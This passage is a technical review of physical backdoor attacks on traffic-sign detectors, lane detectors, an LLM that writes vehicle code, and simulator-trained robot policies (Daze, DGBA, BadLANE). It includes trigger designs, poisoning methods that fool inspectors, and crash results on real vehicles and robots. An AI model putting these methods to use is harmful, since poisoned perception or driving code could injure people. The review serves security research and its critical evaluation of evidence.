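The highest rates under varied conditions come from a trigger that is a relation between two objects rather than a pattern. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) used a person under an umbrella. A detector draws a box around each object. The sides of the person's box must lie within the width of the umbrella's box, and the top of the person's box must lie between the umbrella box's top and bottom. The team searched a public collection of 118,287 photographs, found 1,779 that met this rule, and changed only the labels. One version of the attack relabelled the person as a "stop sign", and the other removed the person's label. The team trained two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv8, and filmed real people with umbrellas.

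| Conditions | Distance | Angle | YOLOv3 | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor light | 1–11 m | −90° to 90° | 100.0 / 99.8% | 100.0 / 100.0% |
| Backlit corridor | 4–12 m | 0° | 100.0 / 100.0% | 100.0 / 100.0% |
| Strong sun | 3–9 m | −45° to 90° | 99.6 / 100.0% | 99.9 / 100.0% |
| Shade and sun | 4–8 m | 0° | 99.9 / 99.9% | 100.0 / 100.0% |
| Indoor light | 5.5 m | −180° to 180° | 99.9 / 100.0% | 95.7 / 96.5% |
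| Indoor light | 1–17 m | 0° | 98.7 / 98.3% | 99.5 / 96.4% |

*Share of frames in which the detector called the person a stop sign / missed the person.*

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the geometry, since the relation between the two boxes changes much less with light and viewpoint than a printed pattern does. The umbrella's size probably also helps, because one that is a metre wide spans as many pixels at 5 m as the 20 cm sign does at 1 m. The training photographs probably helped too. They showed real people under real umbrellas in all sorts of light, so the model did not have to generalise from an edited trigger to a physical one.

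The results are given to decimal places, but the evidence behind them is limited. The six videos in the table total 5,880 frames at 60 frames a second, or 98 seconds. The tables also give no results for an unpoisoned detector, which might miss some people under umbrellas anyway. This matters less for the version of the attack that makes the detector label a pedestrian as a stop sign, since an unpoisoned detector is unlikely to make that mistake.

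In three further videos, the people moved the umbrellas, and average success stayed between 95% and 98%. When the umbrella was outside the defined position, false activation averaged between 0.5% and 3.9%, but it reached 11% for one detector in one video, mostly when the umbrella was almost in that position. The bigger drawback for an attacker may be that people hold umbrellas over their heads whenever it rains, so a tester who filmed a wet street would probably notice the backdoor. The method also needs a common arrangement, because it became reliable only when more than 0.9% of the training images contained it.

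### Is it enough to edit the training data?

An attacker would save a lot of work if edited pictures could replace photographs of the real trigger. Wenger and colleagues tested this by photographing sunglasses and a bandana against a blank background and pasting the cut-outs onto faces. Classifiers trained on the edited pictures responded to the real objects about as often as to the pasted ones. This was an easy case because the cut-outs came from photographs of the actual objects and the faces were large and mostly front-facing.

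In *LASERGUIDER*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew coloured laser spots on 5% of the training images of a traffic-sign classifier, then tested it on 676 photographs of real signs with a real laser spot. The attack succeeded if the classifier reported a "stop and yield" sign. The success rate was below 40% with their first guess at how the spots should look. It rose to 90.5% for red, 93.2% for green and 95.3% for blue after they adjusted the size, opacity, position and brightness of the drawn spots.

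The higher figures are likely too optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings that scored best on the same photographs they used for the final result. An attacker who followed this procedure would also need photographs of the real trigger, which editing was supposed to make unnecessary. The settings also worked on other classifiers, reaching 71% to 99.5% on a model called ViT, but those tests used the same photographs too. Some real spots still failed because they were too bright or too dim. One overexposed spot looked like the arrow on a different traffic sign.

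When Xu and colleagues replaced between 10 and 50 of the 806 training examples with a drawn trigger with photographs of the real one, the attack succeeded less often. They think the drawn spots varied more in appearance. If so, variety in the training examples matters more than whether they are real photographs.

Edited triggers have worked less well against object detectors. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Doan and colleagues in which backdoors trained on synthetic triggers carried over badly to physical ones on traffic signs. It also reports that raising the share of edited images in older attacks does not remove the failures. The attack *BadDet+* introduces works better on real signs, but it requires changing the training procedure, which someone who only supplies data cannot do.

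Some attackers could avoid the problem by not editing a trigger into pictures. *Dangerous Cloaking* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022), part of the older work on detectors, used natural objects as triggers and reported strong robustness to distance, angle and lighting across 19 real videos. Qian and colleagues point out that this attack relied on extra training data. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that public image collections already contain everyday objects that can act as triggers once somebody changes the labels. The umbrella attack works the same way. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) describes an attack that puts neither the trigger nor false labels in the training data. The attacker makes faint changes to a few pictures of the target class, and a physical object still activates the backdoor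 in face and animal classifiers.

Reported success rates for attacks on detectors can also overstate their effect on a vehicle. A detector may draw two boxes around one object, one with the attacker's label and one with the correct label, and the usual measure counts this as a success. Dunnett and colleagues re-examined an older attack that scored above 99% on edited images with three detectors. Depending on the detector, 45% to 76% of the triggered objects also had a correct detection, so a car that braked for any reported pedestrian would often have braked despite the attack.

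## Tests on real vehicles

Apart from tests on small robots whose policies come from a tampered simulator, three published experiments have tested a backdoor on a vehicle driving in the real world, with the trigger captured by the vehicle's own camera. In two, the backdoor was in a lane detector, and ordinary software steered by the lanes it detected. In the third, the backdoor was in program code that a language model had written. None of the three used a backdoored policy to drive a full-size car end to end, from camera image to steering and speed.

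### Traffic cones and two unmanned vehicles

Han and colleagues edited two traffic cones into road photographs, one upright and the other lying next to it, in the neighbouring lane and close to the lane boundary. They looked through common traffic datasets without finding this arrangement, which suggests that false activation would be rare. But they did not report a test with ordinary roadworks cones.

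The researchers poisoned the data in two ways. In the simpler version, the lane annotation on the edited photograph is wrong, and a careful inspector could notice it. The other version exploits how training software shrinks photographs to the detector's input size. The attacker adjusts the pixels of a normal photograph so that shrinking it produces a different image, with cones and a road that bends the other way. The annotation matches the full-size photograph that an inspector sees, but not the small one that the detector learns from.

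Han and colleagues altered between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public set of highway pictures, for the simpler version, and trained four lane detectors. They measured the effect as a rotation angle,

$$\alpha = \arccos \frac{\overrightarrow{P_sP_g} \cdot \overrightarrow{P_sP_t}}{\|\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\|\,\|\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}\|},$$

where $P_s$ is the vehicle's position, $P_g$ is the midpoint between the far ends of the true lane boundaries, and $P_t$ is the same point for the detected boundaries. An angle of zero means that the detector points the vehicle in the right direction.

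| | SCNN | LaneATT | UltraFast | PolyLaneNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned detector, cones | 1.2° | 0.9° | 0.8° | 3.1° |
| Backdoored detector, no cones | 0.8° | 0.6° | 0.5° | 2.7° |
| Backdoored detector, cones | 23.1° | 25.7° | 18.5° | 24.0° |
| Shrinking version, left turn read as right | 26.8° | 21.3° | 30.3° | 21.5° |
| Shrinking version, right turn read as left | 34.9° | 22.4° | 23.3° | 21.3° |

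*Average rotation angles. The second and third rows are for the version with wrong annotations.*

The first row serves as a control and shows that cones alone barely disturb an unpoisoned detector. Altering just 20 images, or 0.6% of the training set, was enough to produce an average angle between 16° and 25°.

All these numbers come from edited pictures, 50 with cones and 50 without in each test. An average angle does not show how often the attack worked. It also probably differs from the angle by which a car would turn, because the detectors mark lanes in the image. Han and colleagues mention a success rate of about 96% in their introduction, but their results tables list angles instead. In an appendix, they calculate a conventional success rate and describe it as very low. They explain that this rate counts every lane boundary in the picture, while the attack moves only those of the vehicle's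 own lane.

Han and colleagues tested the attack on a Weston unmanned ground vehicle and a Baidu Apollo D-Kit, a vehicle for developers of self-driving software, in a car park and on an ordinary road. They report the results as pictures and videos. The pictures show all four detectors misreading a real lane beside real cones, and the attack working with the cones at several distances. In one drive, the Weston vehicle misread a right turn as a left turn and hit roadside trees. The paper does not state how many drives there were, how many failed, or how the vehicles behaved on the same stretch without cones.

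The Weston drive therefore shows that a trigger's effect can carry through from perception to planning to the vehicle's motion at least once. The written results for the Apollo vehicle include only wrong lane detections. Neither test produced a success rate that can be compared with the results on edited pictures.

### Mud on a model road

Zhang and colleagues doubted that the cones would work in changing surroundings. They rebuilt the cone attack as a baseline for BadLANE, their own attack, which uses mud as the trigger, and tested both on edited TuSimple images. The attacker aimed to shift all lanes sideways by 60 pixels. The success rate is the share of lane points that the detector placed within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted them.

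| Change at test time | Cones | Mud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 94% |
| Trigger in another position | 55% | 87% |
| Another shape | 85% | 94% |
| Another viewpoint | 64% | 94% |
| Another size | 93% | 93% |
| Sunlight | 51% | 92% |
| Shadow | 52% | 94% |
| Rain | 79% | 94% |
| Snow | 60% | 92% |

*Success rates on the LaneATT detector.*

A rate of 51% here probably means that moving the cones or adding sunlight disabled the backdoor almost completely. A detector that ignores the trigger apparently still gets about half the points "right" by this measure. Across four detectors and four attacks, no rate in this test fell below 50%, and two older attacks stayed at about 53% on one detector whatever the conditions. Zhang and colleagues trained this baseline with the cones in one fixed place, so a version trained with more varied placements might do better.

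BadLANE varied the trigger's shape and position throughout training so that the trigger would work from different viewpoints. Each poisoned image contained 900 pixels, in shades of brown taken from pictures of mud, scattered inside a square 100 pixels wide. The pixels had a new irregular outline and a new position in each image, so the detector had to rely on the presence of enough brown pixels rather than on a particular shape or place.

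To handle changes in weather and light, the researchers trained a second model to draw the triggers. They added mud to a photograph under simulated sun, shadow, rain or snow, and recorded how the inner layers of an unpoisoned lane detector responded. The second model learned to draw a trigger that produced a similar response when added to the same photograph. They trained it by meta-learning, treating each pairing of a photograph with a condition as a separate task. After each batch of tasks, the training algorithm moved the model's parameters part of the way towards those that had worked for the individual tasks. Most of the poisoned images contained triggers from this model, and a few contained mud under one of the simulated conditions.

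Removing the method's parts one at a time showed what each contributed. On LaneATT, the full method averaged about 93% success both under changes of viewpoint and under changes of weather and light. Without the trigger-drawing model, the average for weather and light fell to 83%, while the average for viewpoint hardly changed. With a fixed brown patch instead of shapeless mud, the viewpoint average fell to 71%. On two of the other detectors, the trigger-drawing model reduced success under changes of viewpoint by two to three percentage points.

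The physical test used a Jetbot, a small open-source robot, on an indoor model road. A backdoored LaneATT detector found the lane lines, and a simple program kept the robot between them at 1 km/h. Zhang and colleagues used a straight stretch of road and counted any departure from the lane as a successful attack. In some runs, they placed one of five printed mud stickers, each the size of an A4 sheet, at random on the road. In others, they dirtied up to 10% of the camera lens. They repeated each combination 20 times, for 180 runs in all.

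| | Level camera, 100 lux | Camera tilted down 30°, 100 lux | Level camera, 1,000 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean road and lens | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Mud sticker | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Dirty lens | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

*Runs in which the Jetbot left its lane.*

Altogether, the robot left its lane in 55 of 60 runs with a sticker and 49 of 60 with a dirty lens, compared with 4 of 60 on a clean road. These differences are far too large to be chance, but the differences between the columns could be. The exact 95% interval is 51% to 91% for 15 of 20 runs and 62% to 97% for 17 of 20, so the experiment cannot show whether the brighter light weakened the dirty-lens trigger. The brighter light was also modest compared with direct sun, which can reach about 100,000 lux.

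The main weakness of Zhang and colleagues' test is that they did not run the robot with an unpoisoned detector past the same stickers or with the same dirt on the lens. Either might have made the robot leave its lane anyway. Visual clutter on a road can mislead a model without a backdoor. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected false lane lines onto a track and made small cars with untampered models steer far off course. The dirty-lens results are more doubtful than the sticker results, because the dirt could hide the lane lines.

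The Jetbot runs cover perception, planning and motion, with counted trials, which the cone experiment lacks. However, planning consisted of one short program, and an A4 sticker is roughly as large as the robot. The equivalent on a street would be a patch of mud about the size of a car. Because the robot moves at 1 km/h, the detector also gets many more frames of each sticker than it would at normal driving speed.

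### A commercial chassis with poisoned code

In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested the vehicle closest to a commercial product. They attacked GPT-3.5-turbo, the language model that turned a person's instruction into a short program for the vehicle, by altering six of the 12 examples of instructions and matching programs it worked from. The vehicle's perception model had no backdoor.

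The attack needs both a word and a picture. If the instruction contains a word such as "slowly", the language model writes a program that calls the attacker's function, which has a harmless name. That function behaves normally until the camera software recognises a particular picture of a dog in a helmet, and then it makes the vehicle misbehave.

Liu and colleagues first tested this on Jetbots, with 20 runs for each task and condition. The instruction always contained the trigger word, and only the picture changed.

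| Task and failure | Without the picture | With the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping: leaves the lane | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Following: hits the vehicle ahead | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Parking: fails to park | 5 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The robots failed in about a quarter of the runs without the picture. The counts do not show whether these failures were false activations or ordinary driving errors.

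The larger test used a PIXLOOP-Hooke, a commercial "skateboard" chassis, which is a flat base with wheels, motors and steering that can carry different bodies. In a closed test area, the researchers told it to drive straight slowly and stop behind a cardboard box. It hit the box in 8 of 10 runs with an A4 print of the trigger picture in place and in none of 10 runs without it. The exact 95% confidence interval for the collision rate with the trigger is 44% to 97%, so the true rate could be below half, although the contrast with the untriggered runs is clear.

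Liu and colleagues also checked the vehicle's recorded data and found that the camera software had recognised the picture in eight of the ten triggered runs. They attribute the two misses to distance and angle. All eight runs in which the software recognised the picture ended in a collision, so the attack failed only at perception. In three of those eight, the vehicle began to warn and brake during the last half second, too late to stop. Neither lane-detection experiment separates perception from the vehicle's response in this way.

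This test covers perception, planning and motion on a much larger vehicle than a Jetbot, but a line of code links the trigger to the action. Once the software has recognised the picture, the program is bound to carry out the attack. The 8 of 10 result therefore doesn't show whether a learned policy would respond as reliably to a real object.

### Research in 2025 and 2026

No research paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a test in which a backdoored model drove a full-size car. The closest studies used photographs or recorded video, so they tested perception and sometimes planning, but not motion.

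Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, used an image generator to add cones or mud to training pictures where a lane detector was most sensitive. They then photographed real triggers on closed roads. The success rate was 57% on 100 photographs of cones, taken by day and night, and 62% on 50 photographs of mud, compared with about 74% for both triggers on edited images. Adding rain, blur or obstructions to the cone photographs by software lowered the rate to between 45% and 49%. The edited and real images showed different scenes, so the drop from 74% is not a paired measurement. They also define success by lane points, as Zhang's group did, and give no rate for the same roads without a trigger, so the 57% does not show how often the cones would misdirect a car.

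Attacks on traffic signs have succeeded more often. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) painted a heart on real signs in ink that is visible only under ultraviolet light. On 104 phone photographs taken from 5 metres, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time with two object detectors and two vision-language models. When asked what a car should do, the backdoored vision-language models gave answers such as "stop", so the test covered some planning, though only as text answers. Success dropped sharply when the camera was more than 20 metres away. Yuan and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because a car acts on a sign only when the sign is near. Their argument is more convincing for attacks that make a car detect a false stop sign than for attacks that hide a real one, because some commercial cars remember signs they have already detected.

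Other papers focus on the driving decision. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) tested a driving model on real photographs of a traffic cone (25 images), a football (25) and a red balloon (100). *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a model that predicts the next few seconds of video from a car's front camera. When a yellow rider appears, the backdoored model predicts a clear road, and the planned path no longer avoids the rider. The clips are recordings, so a bad plan never changes the later frames, and the paper does not claim that the result carries over to a car that acts on its own plans. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), which uses the movements of other cars as triggers, tested its attack only in simulation.

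Some attacks that need no backdoor also haven't been tested on full-size cars. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) displayed misleading images on a screen at the back of a lead vehicle to divert the car behind it. They diverted the simulated car on 34 of 39 routes, but their physical test used a DonkeyCar, a model car.

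## From a tampered simulator to two real robots

The lane detectors in the Weston vehicle and the Jetbot learned from photographs of real roads. A policy trained in a simulator has never had data from a real sensor, so its ordinary skill and its backdoor both have to carry over to the robot. Rathbun and colleagues tested whether they do with Daze, their attack that a malicious simulator developer could carry out, on two small wheeled Turtlebot2 robots and on a Fetch, a larger research robot.

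### How Daze works without changing rewards

A robot learning to cross an intersection loses points for hitting another robot, which strongly discourages collisions. A simulator developer often can't change that penalty but does control what happens in the simulated world after each action, which is the only access Daze requires.

Most of the time, the tampered simulator behaves like the original. At each step, it adds the trigger with a small probability $\beta$, so the policy receives $\delta(s)$ instead of $s$. If the policy responds with the target action $a^+$, the simulator discards the action, shows the same state again without the trigger, and continues as normal. If the policy responds with any other action, the robot becomes "dazed", meaning the simulator ignores the policy's commands and moves the robot at random for some number of steps. The customer's reward code then gives the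 robot a low score because it is driving badly.

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy complies, meaning that it outputs $a^+$ when it receives $\delta(s)$. Let $N(s)$ be the return it can expect from acting normally from $s$, and $D(s)$ the return it can expect if a spell of random actions comes first. The triggered state is then worth

$$V(\delta(s)) = p\,N(s) + (1-p)\,D(s).$$

With invented values of 200 for $N$ and 150 for $D$, this is $150 + 50p$, which is highest when the policy always complies. A learning algorithm that maximises return will therefore move towards compliance, even though nobody has altered the rewards.

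The policy loses no reward in training by obeying the trigger, because the simulator never carries out the target action. It can learn to output "full speed ahead" in front of another robot because the crash that would follow never happens in training. On a physical robot, the motors carry out the command.

For continuous commands such as wheel speeds, the spell of random actions lasts longer the further the command was from the target. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Daze succeeded in 92% of triggered states with spells of the standard length, but in only 40% when the researchers cut them to about an eighth of that length. This supports the explanation that the policy learns to comply because doing so avoids the random actions.

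### Two theorems and their assumptions

Call the original task $M$ and the tampered one $M'$. Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about them, both of which rest on the assumption that acting at random is never the best choice. To state it, they call a policy $\pi$ reasonable if, in every state $s$,

$$V_\pi(s) > \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \mathcal{U}(A)}\big[Q_\pi(s, a')\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}(A)$ picks an action uniformly at random, and $Q_\pi(s, a')$ is the expected return from taking $a'$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The inequality means that a single random action in any state would lower the policy's expected return. The assumption is that for every unreasonable policy, some reasonable policy does better from every state.

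**Theorem 1 (attack success).** If a policy $\pi^*$ is optimal in $M'$, then $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\pi^*(\delta(s)), a^+) = 0$ for every normal state $s$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ measures how far an action is from the target. For continuous commands, any action within a set tolerance counts as zero error.

**Theorem 2 (stealth).** If $\pi^*$ is optimal in $M'$, it is also optimal in $M$ in every normal state.

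The proof compares $M'$ with an intermediate task that shows the same triggers and dazed states but always leaves the policy in control. The best achievable return in that task is the same as in $M$, because a policy can ignore the extra markings. The best return in $M'$ cannot be higher, because $M'$ differs from the intermediate task only by sometimes taking control away. A policy that always complies never loses control, so it reaches this best return. A policy that sometimes refuses acts at random part of the time and, by the assumption, gets a lower return. Theorem 2 follows because an optimal policy in $M'$ never becomes dazed, so it only has to solve the original task.

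The assumption can fail in ordinary situations. Rathbun and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing between two equally long paths, where a random choice doesn't reduce its reward. They argue that Daze should still work as long as the agent can later reach states in which random actions do reduce it. The intersection robot may be close to such a case. While it waits for the other robot, wheel commands drawn at random between −1 and 1 roughly cancel out, so a short daze probably reduces its reward very little just when the attacker most wants it to move. The robot still learned the target action, which suggests that the weaker condition of reaching harmful states later was enough.

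The theorems also require that normal, triggered and dazed states never overlap. A policy's action depends only on its input, so if a normal depth image were identical to a triggered one, the policy could not wait in one case and accelerate in the other.

Even when the assumptions hold, the theorems describe optimal policies, which training only approximates. Like the SleeperNets proof, the theorems cover only the simulated task.

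### The intersection and the waiter

Rathbun and colleagues built both tasks in PyBullet, a robot simulator, and trained each policy for two million time steps with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each observation was a stack of eight 84×84-pixel depth images, in which each pixel's value represents distance. A single image would not show whether the other robot was moving.

In "Intersection", one Turtlebot2 approaches from the south and another from the east. The eastern robot stops before the crossing for a random time, then is equally likely to drive straight across or turn right. Besides the 200 points for arriving and the penalty for a collision, the learning robot earns points for progress. It loses 5 points for every step in the intersection before the other robot has crossed, and 5 for every step within 0.6 metres of that robot. Its two outputs are the speeds of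 its left and right wheels, and the target action is $[1, 1]$, which drives both wheels forward at full speed.

In "Waiter", the Fetch has to carry a red ball on a plate to a table three metres away. It earns points for progress and 100 for arriving, and the episode ends if the ball falls off. It controls its forward speed and turning speed. The target action is again $[1, 1]$, which here produces the accelerating left turn.

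Both tasks used the plus sign as the trigger. In the simulator, its position, size and pixel values varied slightly during training, so the policy would not depend on one exact version. In the laboratory, the researchers hung the foam version from the ceiling in front of the robot.

Rathbun and colleagues also made the simulated and real scenes as similar as they could. The two had nearly the same dimensions, and flat walls around both kept background objects out of the image. The real depth images were noisier, but the researchers found this had little effect on how well the policies performed.

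### The success rates come from the simulator

Despite the paper's heading "Real World Environments", all the results below come from the simulated versions of the two tasks.

| | Intersection: attack success | Intersection: clean return | Waiter: attack success | Waiter: clean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daze | 92.3% ± 6.4 | 226.7 ± 14.2 | 93.2% ± 6.2 | 392.7 ± 89.1 |
| TrojDRL | 65.5% ± 21.9 | 223.8 ± 13.9 | 5.4% ± 6.2 | 375.4 ± 130.5 |
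| SleeperNets | 99.8% ± 0.1 | 158.6 ± 137.7 | 74.5% ± 49.4 | 404.3 ± 57.4 |
| No poisoning | – | 238.4 ± 2.1 | – | 441.3 ± 19.1 |

*Averages and standard deviations over 100 simulated episodes and five training runs. Attack success is the share of triggered states in which the action was within 0.2 of the target.*

Daze is the only attack with a success rate above 90% on both tasks. SleeperNets did better on Intersection, but its average clean return fell by a third. Its very large standard deviations suggest that it worked well in some training runs and failed badly in others. The comparison is also somewhat uneven. Both older attacks can see and change the rewards, which should help them, but Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous commands because their designers had tested them on games with a few possible actions. On four Atari games, which needed no such adaptation, SleeperNets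 succeeded 100% of the time and Daze between 97.6% and 99.9%.

Daze had a poisoning rate of 1%, but it also left the robot dazed for a further 2.3% of training time steps in Intersection and 1.7% in Waiter. The researchers attribute some of this extra time to the varying trigger, which made the target action harder to learn. They report that higher poisoning rates did not help the older attacks.

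The clean returns indicate how easily a customer might notice a problem. On Intersection, the backdoored policy scored 11.7 points less than the untampered one. Since a failed crossing loses at least the 200 points for arrival, that difference could reflect at most about six extra failures in 100 episodes. On Waiter, the return was 11% lower and varied much more, so some of the backdoored policies probably carried the ball noticeably worse. But a customer with only the tampered simulator would have no untampered policy for comparison, and might attribute the poor performance to a difficult task.

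The same lack of a baseline undermines existing defences, many of which need clean training data. Rathbun and colleagues instead recommend simulators whose code the customer can inspect, though they warn that an inspection could miss the tampering. Checking for odd behaviour during training may not be enough, because ordinary domain randomization can look similar to tampering.

### What happened on the robots

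The hardware evidence consists of the videos and a set of speed histograms from two runs per task, apparently one with the foam and one without.

In the videos without the foam, the intersection robot crossed safely whether the other robot went straight or turned, though it waited several seconds first when the other robot turned. With the foam in view, it began to stop, then drove on and hit the other robot. Its recorded speeds show that it accelerated forward and hardly turned. Without the foam, the Fetch carried its ball slowly to the table. With the foam, it immediately began to turn left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

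In these runs, every step from trigger to harm worked. The robots also had to keep responding for longer than in training. The tampered simulator shows the trigger for one step at a time and discards the policy's action if it is the target action, whereas the foam stayed in place while the robot accelerated. The policy therefore had to repeat the target action in situations created by its earlier target actions, which the simulated success rates do not directly measure.

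The hardware results lack an important control, a run in which an unpoisoned policy meets the same foam. A policy that has only seen plain walls and a few familiar objects might behave strangely when something new hangs in front of it. But general confusion is unlikely to explain the results, because the same kind of foam cross made one robot drive straight ahead and the other turn left, and each did what the researchers had chosen in advance.

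The attack's success rate on hardware is unknown, as is any drop from its rate in simulation. One success in one triggered run gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100%, and this assumes that the researchers did not choose the run from several attempts.

### Conditions that the robot runs did not cover

A depth camera avoids many of the problems that weaken printed triggers. It records how far away the foam is, so the foam's colour, shadows across it and changes in the tint of the lamps have little effect. A cross that hangs well in front of a flat wall also produces a clear outline. The success of these runs therefore gives little reason to expect that a printed pattern would work with a colour camera.

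Rathbun and colleagues noticed that bright objects caused their physical depth camera to return zeros for whole sections of the image. Zeros over the foam could erase part of the trigger. The researchers did not measure how often this made the backdoor fail, or whether such gaps could falsely activate it.

They also did not vary the foam's distance, angle or size systematically on hardware. A robot that drives towards the foam sees it from several distances, but the speed histograms combine the whole run and do not show where the response began or whether it ever lapsed. The plain walls also made the test easier, because chair legs and door frames in an office would fill the depth image with edges that might hide the cross or resemble it.

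The researchers also acted as both attacker and customer. They designed the tasks and the simulated rooms, and they picked target actions that would do harm there. The developer of a general-purpose simulator may not know what a customer's robot will do or how it will interpret its outputs. Full speed on both wheels is dangerous at an intersection but might be harmless in an empty corridor. Daze's robot runs show that a backdoor from a simulator can work on a physical machine, but they do not test whether a developer could plant a useful one without knowing the customer's task.

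### The claim to be first

Rathbun and colleagues describe their runs as the first example of a reinforcement-learning backdoor transferring to real robots, but the publication dates do not settle whether they were first. *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reported tests on a physical TurtleBot3 in a preprint dated 20 January 2026, about two weeks before the Daze preprint appeared. Rathbun and colleagues had probably written a version of their paper months before either preprint, because ICLR, the machine-learning conference that published Daze, closed submissions on 24 September 2025. That deadline does not date the robot runs, however, because authors can often add experiments during review.

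The claim also holds only for reinforcement learning. The cone and mud attacks had already worked on vehicles, and *Robot Collapse* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) had used physical objects to trigger backdoors on two models of robot arm. That attack inserts a malicious module between the language model that plans the arm's task and the vision model that finds the objects, so it does not depend on a policy trained in a simulator. The TurtleBot3 study is much closer to Daze, but its robot used a colour camera to detect the trigger.

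## Sensors and safety layers the attacker does not control

Huang and colleagues used a TurtleBot3 with a colour camera and a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances in a horizontal plane. Their printed floor patch changes only the camera image, because the laser passes above it.

Call the image $x$ and the distance readings $r$. The trigger function is then

$$\delta(x, r) = (\tau(x), r),$$

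where $\tau$ puts the patch into the image. The policy computes its action from both parts, so $r$ can work against the trigger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patch adds 0.8 to a policy's command to turn left, while an obstacle on the left adds 1.0 to its command to turn right. The robot will obey the trigger in open space and ignore it beside the obstacle, although the patch looks the same in both places. A different trigger might avoid this problem. A traffic cone would appear in both the image and the laser scan, and the foam cross at the model intersection appeared in the only sensor that robot's policy used.

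The control stack is a second obstacle, because it can change a command after the policy has issued it. Many robots smooth their commands, for example by sending the motors

$$u_t = \lambda u_{t-1} + (1 - \lambda) a_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the policy's action and $u_t$ is the command that the motors receive. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and a robot at rest, a target action that lasts one step reaches the motors at 20% of its strength. After five such steps in a row it reaches 67%, and after ten, 89%. Smoothing therefore weakens a backdoor that activates in scattered frames much more than one that activates steadily. A layer that stops the robot short of obstacles works differently, since it may block a dangerous command however long the policy repeats it.

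Most simulated attacks face neither obstacle. The attacker's code can edit the whole observation, and the simulator carries out whatever action the policy chooses.

### How DGBA trains the backdoor

Huang's group call their method diffusion-guided backdoor attack (DGBA). They trained the policy in Gazebo, a robot simulator, with camera and LiDAR settings that matched the real robot. The policy takes an 84×84-pixel colour image and 36 distances, one for every ten that the LiDAR measures in a full circle. On the robot, the camera delivers 22 to 24 images a second and the LiDAR about seven scans, so roughly three consecutive images share a scan. The robot must reach a goal indoors without hitting fixed obstacles.

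The researchers first trained an ordinary policy with PPO, the algorithm that Daze's victims also used. They then trained it for 200 more rounds on a mixture of clean and poisoned data. To choose which steps to poison, they ranked them by the size of the advantage,

$$A_t = \hat{R}_t - V(o_t),$$

which is the return estimated from what happened after step $t$ minus the return that the training algorithm had predicted from the observation $o_t$. Steps with a large advantage, positive or negative, change the policy most. The researchers put the patch into the top 5% and trained the policy to respond with a target behaviour, which was to turn left, turn right, drive straight towards an obstacle, or stop.

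The patch covers 16×16 pixels in the lower part of the image, or 3.6% of its area. Its pattern varies during training, because a diffusion model draws it. This is an image generator that learns to remove noise. Training corrupts a patch with random noise $\epsilon$ and adjusts a network $\epsilon_\psi$ to predict that noise from the corrupted patch $p_k$, the camera image $x$ and the noise level $k$, by minimising

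$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\psi(p_k, x, k)\|^2\big].$$

The trained generator starts from random noise and removes it in stages, which gives a different patch each time. This loss does not depend on how the robot responds, so the patches vary, but training does not steer the generator toward patterns that make good triggers.

For the hardware tests, Huang and colleagues sampled one patch from the generator, printed it and laid it on the robot's route in front of an obstacle. They repeated the runs with random starting orientations. The tests therefore covered only one trigger pattern, although training had used many.

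The attacker in this study needs more access than the paper's description suggests. Huang and colleagues say that the attacker can alter a small share of the training data but not the rewards. Yet DGBA also adds a term to the training objective that pulls the policy towards the target action whenever the patch is present. A company that supplies a finished policy could add this term, but someone who only contributes data could not.

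### Success rates on the robot

The table shows results for policies trained with PPO and with TRPO, an older algorithm that strictly limits how much each update can change the policy. Every attack poisoned 5% of the training steps and used the same network and the same random distortions of the patch. Clean success is the share of patch-free runs in which the robot reached its goal without a collision.

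| | PPO: attack success | PPO: clean success | TRPO: attack success | TRPO: clean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGBA | 83.5% | 89.1% | 76.3% | 90.7% |
| BadRL | 57.0% | 87.3% | 46.5% | 88.2% |
| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 82.5% |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% | 88.7% | 11.9% | 87.9% |
| No attack | – | 91.1% | – | 93.4% |

*Results on the physical TurtleBot3.*

DGBA had the highest attack success with both algorithms, and its clean success rate fell by only two to three points. Daze's robot runs produced no success rate, so these figures are the best available evidence of how often a visual backdoor learned in a simulator works on a real robot.

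Huang and colleagues do not state how many trials they ran, so the precision of their results is hard to judge. If 83.5% is a simple success rate, the smallest number of trials that could produce it is 79, with 66 successes, which gives an exact 95% interval of 74% to 91%. But no single number of trials up to 200 could produce all four PPO attack rates, so the researchers either ran more than 200 per attack, ran different numbers for different attacks, or averaged over unequal groups. With 79 or more trials each, the gap between DGBA and BadRL would be too large to attribute to chance. The tables give no spread across training runs, though, and more trials of the same trained model would not show whether a baseline did poorly only because that training run went badly.

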